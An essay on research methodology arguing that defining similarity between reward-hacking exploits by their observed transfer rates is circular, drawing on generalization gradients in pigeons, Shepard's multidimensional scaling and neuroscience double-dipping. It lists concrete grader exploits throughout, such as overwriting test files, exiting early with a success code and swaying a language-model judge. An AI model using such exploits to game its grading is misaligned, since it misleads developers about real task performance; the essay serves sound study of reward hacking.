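# Circularity in defining reward-exploit similarity by observed transfer

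## Loopholes, exploit transfer and generalization gradients

In studies of reward hacking, where AI models earn high scores without doing the work their designers wanted, researchers train a model to cheat in one way and then count how often it cheats in others. They want to know whether the cheating spreads mainly to methods that resemble the trained one. The answer is informative only if they define resemblance independently of whether the cheating spread. If an experimenter calls two methods dissimilar because cheating did not spread from one to the other, the reasoning is circular, since the absence of spread between dissimilar methods is then true by definition.

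### Loopholes and exploits

Large language models usually go through a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a rule that compares final answers, or a second language model. Developers generally want more than any of these graders can check. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r*(x, y) for the true value of an output y given a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy that training uses instead. They say reward hacking occurs when optimization systematically moves a model towards outputs that maximize r̃ while r* falls.

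A loophole is a flaw in a task's reward or grading that lets a model score well without doing the intended work. An exploit is model behaviour that takes advantage of a loophole, so a loophole can exist without being exploited. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied language-model judges that sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. A model can learn such an exploit only if it produces the string and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which the model produces the string by the rate at which the judge accepts it, and called the result exposure. The flaw with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation set in, whereas the flaw with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six.

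Loopholes also vary in kind and difficulty. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each type with its own exploitable checking program. Some exploits only require inserting a particular string as a comment, while others were relatively difficult for the best open coding models of the time. In one set of experiments, EleutherAI trained models on 13 types and tested them on the other 13.

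### Transfer rate

In such an experiment, the trained exploit is the one that training rewarded or demonstrated, and the model is expected to repeat it. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* raises the open question of whether reinforcing one such behaviour also makes a model more likely to reward hack in other contexts, where the hack may require different actions. If so, a harmless trick learned in training could lead to serious cheating in deployment.

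The transfer rate is the increase in how often a model exploits one loophole after training on another, in percentage points unless stated otherwise. It is measured as an increase because models exploit some loopholes without any such training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, training on the gaming of coding tasks raised sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, a transfer rate of 22.5 points. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%, or 24.1 points. The two increases are similar in percentage points, but sycophancy rose by a factor of about 1.6 and code gaming by a factor of almost seven. The apparent pattern of transfer therefore depends partly on the unit, regardless of how similarity is defined.

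A low transfer rate can result from the model not recognizing the resemblance between the new loophole and the old one, but it can also have causes unrelated to similarity. The model may recognize the new loophole but lack the skill to exploit it, or, in the terms of Lyu and colleagues, it may rarely produce the behaviour that this particular grader would accept.

### The generalization gradient

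Averages over many loopholes hide a lot of variation. In an early study, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, training a model on four hackable datasets made it reward hack 2.6 times as often on four others, but the rate rose by 19 percentage points on one of those and by only one point on another. Similarity to the training data may partly explain the difference.

To test that idea, an experimenter needs a similarity metric, which is a rule that assigns each pair of loopholes a number, called a distance, that is larger when they are less alike. (The word "metric" is used loosely here. Mathematicians require the distance from A to B to equal the distance from B to A, but a measure without this property could still be useful.) A generalization gradient is the curve of transfer rate plotted against distance from the trained exploit.

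The term "generalization gradient" comes from the psychology of learning. Responses to a new stimulus typically weaken as it becomes less like the familiar ones. Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, note that researchers often use the shape of the resulting curve to infer what a participant has learned. Blough, in *Avian Visual Cognition*, describes a classic 1956 experiment in which Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit at 550 nanometres. They then stopped the rewards and showed the birds 11 wavelengths between 490 and 610 nanometres in random order. The birds pecked less as the light moved away from 550 in either direction.

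This gradient is informative because its horizontal axis is wavelength, a physical quantity whose values the experimenters knew before any bird pecked. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* reports that the great majority of current research on human generalization also measures distances between stimuli by their physical properties.

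Blough draws only modest conclusions from the pigeon curve. The birds pecked more at 560 nanometres than at 540, though both are 10 nanometres from the trained light, so equal differences in wavelength may not be equal differences in similarity for a pigeon. They also pecked about equally at 540 and 570, which are probably not similar to each other. Two stimuli can therefore draw the same response while differing from the trained one in different ways. Likewise, loopholes with the same transfer rate may not be similar to each other.

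Loopholes have no wavelength. An experimenter who wants an axis for them has to construct one, and the whole difficulty begins there.

### How researchers read steep and flat gradients

The gradient is appealing because it might distinguish two things a model could have learned from the same training. One is an exploit heuristic, a trick the model uses in situations that resemble those where training rewarded it. The other is reward-seeking, a disposition to pursue a high score for its own sake, by whatever route the task offers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking more exactly, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper adds that a model can consistently take high-scoring actions with no internal concept of reward.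 Counting exploits of the trained kind therefore cannot show which of the two a model has learned.

Transfer to other loopholes looks more promising. A heuristic depends on resemblance, so a model with only a heuristic should exploit loopholes close to the trained one and mostly leave distant ones alone. If transfer falls steeply as loopholes become less similar, researchers take that as a sign of exploit heuristics. A reward-seeker should exploit any loophole it can find and use. *Physics of RL* includes this breadth in its loose definition of a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across a set of environments and then acts accordingly. Roughly even transfer is therefore the sign of reward-seeking. The difference matters in practice because developers can hope to contain a heuristic by closing the loophole it was learned from and others like it, while a reward-seeker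 would move on to other loopholes.

Both inferences are weaker than they sound. Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might follow simple habits about pleasing users in ordinary chat, yet reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. Its gradient would fall steeply even though it was seeking reward in those tasks. Uniform transfer is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes motives that are similar to reward-seeking and about as plausible, such as a drive to be deployed regardless of reward, and some of these could produce the same pattern. So could a large enough collection of separate tricks, if the experimenter happened to test only loopholes that the collection covered.

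Psychologists have had a similar problem interpreting generalization gradients. They have usually taken a gradient that falls away from the trained stimulus as evidence of learning by similarity, and one that keeps rising past it as evidence of a learned rule. But when Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of learning task whose gradients seemed to differ in shape, most of the difference in their first experiment came from how participants were tested.

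A further requirement applies to both readings: the distances must mean something apart from the transfer. A common model in the psychology of generalization, used in the study of fear learning above, shows why. With a single trained stimulus, the response to a test stimulus at distance d is

response = v · e^(−λd)

where v is the strength of what the learner acquired and λ sets how quickly the response decays. If v is zero the response is flat at zero whatever λ may be, so even transfer suggests reward-seeking only when it is well above zero. More important here, λ and d enter the formula only as a product. Double every distance and halve λ, and each predicted response stays exactly as it was. "Steep" has no content until something other than the responses has fixed the scale of the distances.

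Flat gradients have the same problem. Equal transfer rates make a flat line in whatever order they are plotted, but interpreting that line still requires a judgement about distance. Six trivial variants of the trained loophole would show even transfer, and a model with one narrow heuristic could produce it. Even transfer is therefore evidence of reward-seeking only if some of the tested loopholes really were unlike the trained one.

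An independent distance is fixed without using the transfer results it is meant to predict, as wavelength was for the pigeons. A fitted distance is computed from observed transfer, adjusted to match it, or chosen because it agrees with it. Fitting can be legitimate. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) built psychological spaces by finding distances that made the probability of generalization an invariant monotonic function of distance. But when only one set of transfer rates is available, a fitted distance can guarantee a falling gradient regardless of what the model has learned.

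### An invented example

Suppose an experimenter trains a model to pass coding tasks by overwriting a test file, then measures its behaviour on six other loopholes. Each letter below stands for both a loophole and its exploit. The experiment and its figures are invented.

| Label | Exploit | Transfer rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Overwriting a test file | Trained exploit |
| B | Returning stored expected answers | 60 |
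| C | Ending the program early with a success code | 50 |
| D | Supplying an object that equals everything | 40 |
| E | Altering a timing record | 30 |
| F | Writing text that sways a language-model judge | 20 |
| G | Stuffing an answer with keywords for a rubric | 10 |

If the model had exploited B in 5% of attempts before training, it would do so in 65% afterwards.

The table lists its rows in order of transfer rate and does not measure their distance from A. If B is placed one step from A, C two steps, and so on to G at six, the transfer rate falls by 10 points a step, but that even spacing is arbitrary. One observer might well conclude that the model has learned a heuristic about interfering with software tests, which helps a lot with stored answers and hardly at all with keywords. Another could use the same six numbers to argue that the model seeks reward everywhere, since every rate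 rose, and that F and G lag because a judge or a rubric is harder to fool than a test script.

An experimenter who says that G is far from A must have a reason that doesn't depend on G's rate. If the 10 points are their only reason for calling G far, then "transfer to G was low because G is far from A" means only that transfer to G was low.

It is possible to meet this demand. Wang and colleagues, for instance, sort exploits by whether they attack surface features of the output, the reasoning behind it, the evaluator, or the surrounding environment of tools and tests. They put rewriting tests in the environment class and manipulating a judge in the evaluator class. An experimenter who adopted that scheme beforehand could have said that F was further from A than another exploit of the test environment was. The experimenter would still have had to decide in advance how to turn classes into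 numbers, and the scheme might predict transfer badly.

Lyu and colleagues worked in this order on a related problem, predicting which loophole a model would discover rather than how far an exploit would spread once learned. Before training, they audited the judge, sampled the untrained model's habits, and recorded which flaw they expected the model to exploit first. They named the right flaw in nine of the ten runs set aside for such predictions. Their one wrong prediction shows that the results could contradict them.

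## How fitting distance to transfer guarantees a gradient

If an experimenter computes distance from the transfer rates, transfer falls with distance in every possible data set. The proof uses no facts about models or loopholes. The experimenter therefore cannot be shown to be wrong in the way that Lyu and colleagues were.

### The derivation

Write t(X) for the transfer rate to a loophole X, and suppose the experimenter sets X's distance from the trained exploit by the rule

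d(X) = f(t(X))

where f is strictly decreasing, which means that a higher rate always gives a smaller distance. Take any two loopholes X and Y with d(X) < d(Y). Their rates cannot be equal, since equal rates give equal distances. Nor can t(X) be the lower rate, since X would then have the larger distance. That leaves only t(X) > t(Y), so the nearer loophole has the higher transfer rate.

The argument holds for any set of transfer rates, including random ones. If all the rates are equal, all the distances are equal too, so the plot is a single point rather than a flat line.

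The rule also determines the shape of the curve. Because f is strictly decreasing, it has an inverse, so every loophole must lie on the curve t = f⁻¹(d). If the experimenter chooses d = 70 − t, the gradient is the straight line t = 70 − d. If they choose d = ln(70/t) instead, the same data fall on t = 70e^(−d), the exponential decay that psychologists often use to model generalization. Exploiting would then decay exponentially with distance only because the experimenter chose a logarithm.

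The table shows the distances that the rule d = 70 − t gives for the invented model's six transfer rates, before and after the rates are shuffled among the loopholes.

| Loophole | Original rate | Distance | Shuffled rate | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, returning stored answers | 60 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| C, ending the program early | 50 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| D, object that equals everything | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
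| E, altering a timing record | 30 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| F, swaying a judge | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| G, stuffing in keywords | 10 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

Both versions give the same six points on the plot, with only the letters beside them moved: (10, 60), (20, 50), (30, 40), (40, 30), (50, 20) and (60, 10). All 720 ways of assigning the six rates to the six loopholes give these same points. After this shuffle, keyword stuffing is closer to overwriting a test file than returning stored answers is, and the gradient looks as convincing as before.

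An experimenter is free to define "distance" as another name for low transfer, but cannot then present the falling curve as a discovery. Psychologists once defined similarity in this way. Blough recalls a time when a chapter on similarity in animals would have defined it by how much the animals responded to each stimulus. The psychologist Paul Meehl quotes a passage about a parallel case, the strength of a reinforcer such as food, which researchers could define comprehensively only by how much learning it produced. The passage calls that definition circular if strength is then treated as a factor that determines how much an animal learns. Shepard saw that the same problem seemed to make the search for a law of generalization "entirely circular", before he found a way round it.

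### The lost test between reward-seeking and heuristics

Suppose a second model, after the same training, exploits all six loopholes at rates between 58 and 62 points. By the rule d = 70 − t, every loophole has a distance between 8 and 12. One researcher concludes that the model generalizes broadly, and another that the six loopholes are all alike, so a narrow trick was bound to work on all of them. These should be competing explanations, since the first suggests reward-seeking and the second suggests an exploit heuristic. But under this rule "every transfer rate is at least 58" and "every distance is at most 12" are the same statement, so no measurement could show which researcher is right.

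If distance is fitted to transfer rates, no set of results can count against either hypothesis. The best evidence for reward-seeking would be a high transfer rate to a loophole very unlike the trained one. A fitted distance rules this out, because a loophole at distance 60 has a transfer rate of 10 by definition. It also rules out a low transfer rate to a loophole very like the trained one, which would count against the heuristic account.

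The two models still look different on the plot. The second model's points cluster near the top of the line, while the first model's are spread along it. This difference was already visible in the transfer rates, which average 35 points for the first model and about 60 for the second, and the distances add no further information about it.

A fitted distance also reflects every other cause of low transfer. If a model's transfer rate to F were low only because it wrote unpersuasive text, the rule would still place F far from the overwritten test file. If further training then taught the model to write persuasively, the fitted distance would shrink, although neither loophole had changed.

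Developers have a more practical objection, because they would like to use similarity to decide which untested loopholes to worry about after a model has learned one exploit. The rule d = 70 − t gives no distance for a loophole until someone measures the transfer to it, and by then they no longer need a prediction.

### Partly fitted distances

Few researchers would openly set distance equal to 70 minus the transfer rate. They are more likely to let the results influence the distances indirectly. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes completely circular analyses, in which the assumptions predetermine the results whatever the data, from the more common case in which the results still reflect the data but the assumptions distort them to some degree. The severity of the distortion depends largely on how much freedom the researcher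 had to adjust the analysis.

Weighted features can offer a great deal of freedom. Suppose an experimenter lists several ways in which a loophole may differ from the trained one, gives each difference a weight, and adds up the weights to get a distance. Three differences from overwriting a test file are enough to show the problem:

- the exploit leaves the grader's files and records alone (weight w₁)
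- it targets something other than the tests of correctness (weight w₂)
- the grader reads prose instead of running code (weight w₃)

Returning stored answers (B) differs from the trained exploit only in the first respect, altering a timing record (E) only in the second, and stuffing in keywords (G) in all three. The distances are therefore

d(B) = w₁, d(E) = w₂, d(G) = w₁ + w₂ + w₃

To reproduce the original distances of 10, 40 and 60, the experimenter sets the weights to 10, 40 and 10. These weights suggest that the target of an exploit matters a lot and that tampering with files matters little. If the transfer rates of B and E were swapped, weights of 40, 10 and 10 would also fit perfectly, and the experimenter would have an equally plausible explanation in which tampering with files is what matters.

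With six loopholes and six features, the experimenter has six equations in six unknown weights. As long as no feature duplicates a combination of the others, there is a set of weights that reproduces the transfer rates, whatever they are. If the constant 70 is also adjustable, five features are enough. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the equivalent result for brain scans. If researchers record 100 patterns of activity at 100 points in the brain, a classifier that weights those points can separate the patterns into two experimental conditions without error, even if a random number generator produced the patterns.

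Using fewer features reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the experimenter uses ordinary least squares to fit a constant and the weights of only three features to the six transfer rates. Averaged over all 720 shuffles of the rates, the fit explains 60% of their variance, so explaining 60% of the variance in the real rates would not by itself support the three features. In general, the average is k/(n − 1) for k features and n loopholes.

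Restricting the weights helps somewhat. For the shuffled rates in the table, B, E and G need distances of 50, 20 and 30, which forces w₃ to be −40. This would mean that a loophole is more like an overwritten test file when the grader reads prose. An experimenter who had ruled out negative weights beforehand would have had to accept a failure. But it is hard to restrict the weights much further on general grounds. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, review evidence that the weight people give to a feature changes with the context and the task. In one study, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar in the context of pets than with no context. An experimenter has no standard set of weights for general similarity to check the fitted ones against.

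Categories can also be fitted, if the experimenter redraws them after seeing the results. Suppose an experimenter adopts the classes of Wang and colleagues, which separate attacks on the environment from attacks on the evaluator. The experimenter expects little transfer from the test file to the judge, but F turns out to be 55 points. The experimenter might naturally decide that a test file is also an evaluator and merge the two classes. If F had been 20, the same experimenter would probably have kept them separate. Either choice is defensible, but when the transfer rate decides between them, the agreement between categories and transfer is no longer evidence for the categories.

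A simple division into near and far shows the effect of this freedom. There are 20 ways to divide six loopholes into a near three and a far three. For the rates in the example, only one puts 60, 50 and 40 in the near group and 30, 20 and 10 in the far group, with averages of 50 and 20. If the categories had nothing to do with transfer, an experimenter who fixed the division in advance would have a 5% chance of choosing this one, while an experimenter who divided the loopholes after seeing the rates could always choose it.

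*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error with neurons. Researchers compare firing rates before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by baseline activity and find that the quiet ones fired more afterwards. But a low baseline reading is partly due to chance, so quiet neurons would tend to show an increase even if the manipulation had done nothing.

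Adjustments to verbal judgements are harder to catch, because the experimenter may not notice making them. Medin and colleagues, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, point out that any two things share an arbitrary number of properties and differ in an arbitrary number of others, so calling them similar means little until one says in what respect. For example, keyword stuffing and overwriting a test file both corrupt the evidence on which a grade depends, but one is a piece of prose and the other is an operation on a file. Someone who knows that transfer between them was 10 points will easily think of this difference, while someone who believes it was 60 will think of the equally real similarity.

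Education researchers met this problem long ago. The psychologist Edward Thorndike held that training in one task helps with another to the extent that the two have identical elements, but he left it unclear what an element was. If one observes transfer first and then infers which elements must have been identical, "the reasoning is obviously circular", according to a book from the US National Academies. The same criticism applies to any account of exploit transfer that someone writes after seeing the results, with "similar features" in place of "elements".

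Finally, an experimenter can compute several metrics, none of them fitted to the data, and report the one that agrees best with transfer. Each metric is innocent on its own, and the circularity enters with the choice. Here it is possible to calculate the damage. A common measure of agreement is the rank correlation, which compares two orderings and equals −1 when the nearest loophole has the highest transfer rate, the next nearest the second highest, and so on to the end. For six loopholes it is

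ρ = 1 − ΣD²/35

where D is the difference between a loophole's rank by distance and its rank by transfer.

Of the 720 possible orderings, one gives −1. Five others differ from it by a single swap of neighbours and give −0.94. Six differ by two separate swaps of neighbours and give −0.89, and another nine give −0.83. In total, 21 orderings reach −0.83 or stronger, so an arbitrary metric has a 21/720 or 2.9% chance of doing so. That would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But if the experimenter tries 20 independent arbitrary metrics, the chance that at least one of them reaches −0.83 is

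1 − (1 − 21/720)²⁰ ≈ 0.45

or about 45%. Trying 20 metrics may sound excessive, but the options multiply quickly. Five language models that turn text into numerical coordinates, each applied to four ways of describing the loopholes, already make 20.

The 45% figure assumes that the metrics are independent, which real metrics rarely are. Two metrics that use the same descriptions will tend to rank the loopholes similarly, so trying both gives less than two independent chances of a lucky match. For a typical set of overlapping metrics, the true figure would be between 2.9% and 45%.

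Searching is not a fallacy in itself. Kriegeskorte and colleagues say that a test on the same data is legitimate if it calculates how often the same search would find an effect this strong in pure noise. For 20 independent metrics that probability is 45%, and the mistake is to report 2.9%. But researchers may no longer know how many options they tried. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes people alternating for months between preliminary plots and preliminary statistics until they lose track of which came first. When judgements are reworded and categories redrawn, it is doubtful that anyone could count the alternatives even in principle.

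### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call it "double dipping" when researchers use the same data to select an effect and to test it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 papers, published in five prestigious journals in 2008, that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity. They found double dipping in 57 of the papers (42%) and could not tell whether it occurred in another 20. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because any distortion from double dipping may be small or may affect a result that the main claim doesn't depend on.

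The error from this kind of circularity can also be large. In one demonstration, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or, in a second task, whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to pick out the points in a brain region that responded differently between conditions. Then they divided the scans into two halves, trained a classifier on one half, and tested it on the other. It identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same procedure was about as accurate on random numbers. Splitting the scans didn't prevent this because the test half had already helped to determine which points were chosen. When the researchers selected the points independently of the test data, accuracy on the real scans fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the task.

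Another simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues closely matches the shuffled loopholes. They generated random responses for 500 imaginary neurons under seven conditions and assigned each neuron to whichever of seven ideal response curves it happened to fit best. The average response of each group then showed a strong, highly significant preference for particular conditions, although the data contained no preferences. Arranging loopholes by their transfer rates and then plotting transfer against the arrangement is the same operation. Picking the best of 20 metrics matches another of their examples just as exactly. In that example, a researcher tests many neurons, keeps one that passes a significance threshold, and then tests it again on the same data. The neuron is bound to pass again, and neither test corrects for the search.

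Double dipping misleads because chance fluctuations influence the selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that if only true effects determined the selection, the results would not be distorted. A fitted distance, by contrast, can mislead even without noise. If an experimenter measured each transfer rate over a million attempts, so that the error was negligible, a distance defined as 70 minus the rate would still predict the rate perfectly.

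For the same reason, a precaution that works in brain imaging can fail here. Suppose the experimenter uses half of the model's attempts at each loophole to compute distances, then plots these against the transfer rates in the other half. The chance errors in the two halves are independent, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues require. Transfer will still fall almost perfectly with distance, because a loophole that the model exploited often in one half will also be exploited often in the other. The split can show that the six rates really differ, but not that they differ because of similarity. Extra attempts won't fix the best-of-20 problem either, because the lucky match there comes from having only six loopholes to put in order, however precisely the experimenter has measured each one.

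*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) offers a category that fits this case better. It separates circular analysis of noise, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues studied, from circular analysis of knowledge, in which researchers explain the same aspect of the data twice, once as something already known and again as a new discovery. A fully fitted distance is a clear example of the second kind, since the experimenter already knows that G's transfer rate was 10 points and restates it as a distance of 60.

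Rubinov mainly objects to new ideas that succeed only because researchers test them against a weak alternative that leaves out what researchers already know. This objection can also apply to distances that are only partly fitted. An experimenter might show that a metric predicts transfer better than chance, when researchers already knew that a judge or a rubric is harder to fool than a test script. If the metric happens to place the harder loopholes further away, it will easily beat chance but may add nothing to a ranking of the loopholes by difficulty.

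## When a distance derived from transfer can still be tested

The rule d = 70 − t could not fail because the experimenter had trained only one exploit, overwriting the test file (A), so each transfer rate determined a separate distance. Suppose the experimenter now trains a fresh copy of the model to return stored answers (B). Under the rule, B is already 10 from A, and ending the program early (C) is 20 from A. If these are distances in the ordinary sense, B and C can be at most 30 apart, so transfer between them should be at least 40 points. A measured rate of 5 would give a distance of 65, which is inconsistent with the other two distances.

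This is a weak test because the experimenter can change the constant. With d = 105 − t, the three distances become 45, 55 and 100, and the loopholes fit exactly on a line with A between the other two. But with more trained exploits and less freedom in placing them, a fitted distance can fail the test badly. Roger Shepard worked out how to fit distances of this kind for animals and colours.

### Shepard's way out of the circle

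Shepard wanted one law relating generalization to the difference between stimuli. Physical differences would not work, because an animal's responses need not fall evenly, or even steadily, as physical difference grows. The most basic psychological measure of difference was the generalization data themselves, so using it would have made the law circular. Shepard instead stopped treating wavelength as the fixed axis and required one psychological scale to fit many generalization gradients at once. He compared this solution to Newton's, who reached universal laws of motion only by giving up the earth as a fixed point of reference.

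Shepard first did this in 1965, with the pigeons. Guttman and Kalish had collected gradients from training at several wavelengths besides 550 nanometres, and these had different shapes when plotted against wavelength. The gradient around 550 fell less steeply on its right side, and the one around 570 fell less steeply on its left. Blough describes the gradients centred on 550, 570, 580 and 600 as all rather flat near 570. Shepard therefore moved the wavelengths near 570 closer together, mainly by shrinking the gap between 560 and 580, and made smaller changes elsewhere. After these changes, the five gradients he was using had about the same shape, and each was roughly symmetrical around its trained wavelength.

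Shepard adjusted these distances until they agreed with the responses, but this is not circular because he could not adjust them for one gradient at a time. Stretching the scale to fit the gradient around 550 also changes the other four. If birds trained at 550 had responded as though 560 and 580 were nearly the same colour, and birds trained at 600 as though they were far apart, no stretch would have fitted both. Blough notes that success "is not preordained", because the same underlying scale must determine all the gradients.

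The same reasoning gives a test for loopholes that assumes only that transfer falls with distance. Suppose an experimenter trains separate models on A, B, swaying a judge (F) and stuffing in keywords (G), and finds that transfer is lowest between A and G. If the four loopholes lie on a line, A and G must be its ends. Transfer from A was 60 points to B and 20 to F, so B is nearer to A than F is, and must be further from G. A model trained on G should therefore transfer more to F than to B. If it transfers more to B, the four loopholes do not lie on a line.

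### Multidimensional scaling and the colour circle

Loopholes may well differ in more than one respect, in which case placing them on a line is too restrictive. Multidimensional scaling places items in a space so that the distances between them match their measured dissimilarities, or rank in the same order. Earlier versions needed a formula, chosen beforehand, to turn the data into distances. In the early 1960s, Shepard dropped the formula and required only that the distances have the right order (Meulman, *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*).

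His program began with n items in n − 1 dimensions, where it could reproduce the order exactly. It then flattened the arrangement into fewer dimensions while shifting the points to preserve the order as far as possible. Shepard looked for the smallest number of dimensions that left an acceptably small disagreement. His colleague Joseph Kruskal supplied an explicit measure of disagreement, called stress, which in its raw form is

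stress = Σ(δ̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j on the map, and the values δ̂ᵢⱼ are as close to these distances as they can be while keeping the order of the data. If the map has the order exactly right, the stress is zero.

The order of the distances alone can be enough to determine a map. Blough describes a demonstration that uses the airline distances between 15 or more American cities. The distances are first distorted in a way that keeps their order, for instance by taking logarithms. A scaling program given the distorted distances still puts the cities in their correct places, and it also recovers the distortion. Fifteen cities make 105 pairs, and very few arrangements of the cities keep all 105 distances in the right order.

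Shepard's best-known map used similarity judgements that Ekman had collected for 14 spectral colours. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, so no two visible colours are further apart in wavelength. In Shepard (1994), *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, the 14 points lie close to a circle on which violet and red are near each other and green is further from both. This arrangement closely matches Newton's colour circle. Stretching the wavelength axis could not have produced it, because the ends of a stretched line are still the points furthest apart.

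On this map, similarity fell with distance in a roughly exponential curve. The fall itself was not a discovery, because Shepard had required it, and he says explicitly that the circle emerged as a consequence of this requirement. But he had not required two dimensions to be enough, the points to lie close to a smooth curve, or the arrangement to resemble Newton's color circle.

Ekman's data came from people's judgements rather than from generalization, and the pigeons' generalization data covered too narrow a range of wavelengths to show a circle. Blough describes two later pigeon studies that used other measures. Riggs and colleagues showed the birds stripes that alternated rapidly between two wavelengths and recorded the electrical response of the retina. Their map of 12 wavelengths formed part of a circle. Schneider rewarded pigeons for pecking one key when two lights matched and another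 when they differed, and used their accuracy to measure dissimilarity. His 11 wavelengths formed a more complete circle.

As a further check, Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked people with normal colour vision and people known to be colour-blind to rank the similarities of all pairs of nine colours. The rankings from people with normal vision produced the circle, but for colour-blind participants it collapsed along the red-green dimension. When the same people saw only the names of the colours, the colour-blind participants' rankings produced the full circle too. The map of seen colours therefore changed where their colour blindness, which was established independently, would lead us to expect. This would be hard to explain if scaling produced a circle whatever the data.

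### Counting transfer rates against coordinates

Training a separate model on each of the seven loopholes gives 7 × 6 = 42 directed rates, compared with the six that came from training on A alone. Combining the two directions for each pair leaves 21 numbers.

A map of seven loopholes in a plane has 14 coordinates, but only 10 are free to fit the similarities among the 21 pairs. The other four set the map's position (two), rotation (one) and size (one), which do not affect the fit. PRIMER-e, a maker of statistical software, points out that the order of the similarities does not determine a map's orientation or size.

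The advantage grows quickly with the number of loopholes. Training on each of EleutherAI's 26 types of exploit separately would give 325 pairs against 48 free coordinates, but it would take 26 training runs, which is presumably why experimenters prefer to train on several types together. Training on half the types at once, as EleutherAI did, takes far fewer runs but produces only a single gradient with 13 points, which a fitted distance can always match.

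Counting is only a rough guide, however, because non-metric scaling has to reproduce only the order of the 21 numbers, which is easier than reproducing the numbers themselves. *Some Boundary Conditions for a Monotone Analysis of Symmetric Matrices* (Lingoes, 1971) proves Louis Guttman's theorem that n items never need more than n − 2 dimensions to reproduce the order of their similarities. The theorem holds for any real numbers, whether or not they behave like distances. For seven loopholes, the limit is five dimensions.

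| Dimensions of the map | Free coordinates | Pairs to account for | Can the order of the pairs fail to fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 21 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 21 | Yes |
| 3 | 14 | 21 | Not excluded by the theorem |
| 4 | 17 | 21 | Not excluded by the theorem |
| 5 | 19 | 21 | No |

In five dimensions, no pairs are left over to test the map, although by the count there should be two. Seven points all equally far from one another require six dimensions, and tiny shifts of the points can put their distances in whatever order the experimenter needs. Subtracting the same amount from every squared distance preserves that order while drawing the points together, until the figure becomes flat in one direction and fits into five dimensions. Changing the constant from 70 to 105 did much the same for three loopholes, which is why they fitted on a line.

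A five-dimensional map of seven loopholes is therefore as circular as d = 70 − t. It would fit the real rates, the same rates shuffled among the pairs, or random numbers. A good fit is evidence only if the space has few dimensions.

Four loopholes make six pairs, which can be ordered by distance in 720 ways. Points on a plane can reproduce all 720 orders, so any data would fit. Four points can be arranged on a line in 12 ways, counting mirror images as one, and each arrangement allows 10 orders of the distances. A line can therefore reproduce only 120 orders, and a random order would fit one time in six. A line is much harder to fit with seven loopholes. The groups A, B, C, D and D, E, F, G have no pair in common, so a random order has a 1 in 36 chance of fitting both on a line, and it would still have to fit every other group of four.

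There is no such easy calculation for seven loopholes in a plane, but a computer can estimate the answer. The experimenter repeatedly shuffles the 21 values among the pairs, fits a plane to each shuffled version, and counts how often the stress is as low as for the real data. If they also tried maps with one and three dimensions before settling on two, they have to run the same search on each shuffled version.

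The choice of distance rule is also part of the search. If two items differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another, they are 5 apart in a straight line, but 7 apart by what Blough calls the city-block metric, which adds the differences. Evidence from human judgements suggests that this metric suits features people notice separately, such as the size of a circle and the angle of a line inside it. It might suit loopholes too. It also gives the experimenter slightly more freedom, because rotating a map changes city-block distances but not straight-line ones. A map in a plane therefore has 11 free coordinates instead of 10.

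A map that passes such a test can also predict transfer to a new loophole, which d = 70 − t could not. Suppose the experimenter finds an eighth loophole. If transfer is roughly the same in both directions, testing three of the seven trained models on it is enough to place it in the plane, because three distances from known points fix a position. The map then predicts how often the other four models will exploit it, and testing those models could show any of the predictions to be wrong.

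The dispute over whether the second invented model generalizes broadly or the loopholes are all alike is harder to settle this way, because the model's transfer rates are so nearly equal that any ordering of the pairs would reflect only noise. But a different model, trained on each loophole in turn, might produce a good two-dimensional map with keyword stuffing far from the test file. Those distances would be independent of the second model's behaviour. If the second model still transferred at about 60 points across the whole map, the claim that the loopholes are all alike would look much weaker. This argument assumes that loopholes far apart for one model are also far apart for the other, which might be false if the models were trained very differently.

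### Asymmetric transfer

A map has one distance for each pair of loopholes, but the experiment produces two rates, one in each direction. Shepard combined them with the formula

sᵢⱼ = √(pᵢⱼpⱼᵢ / (pᵢᵢpⱼⱼ))

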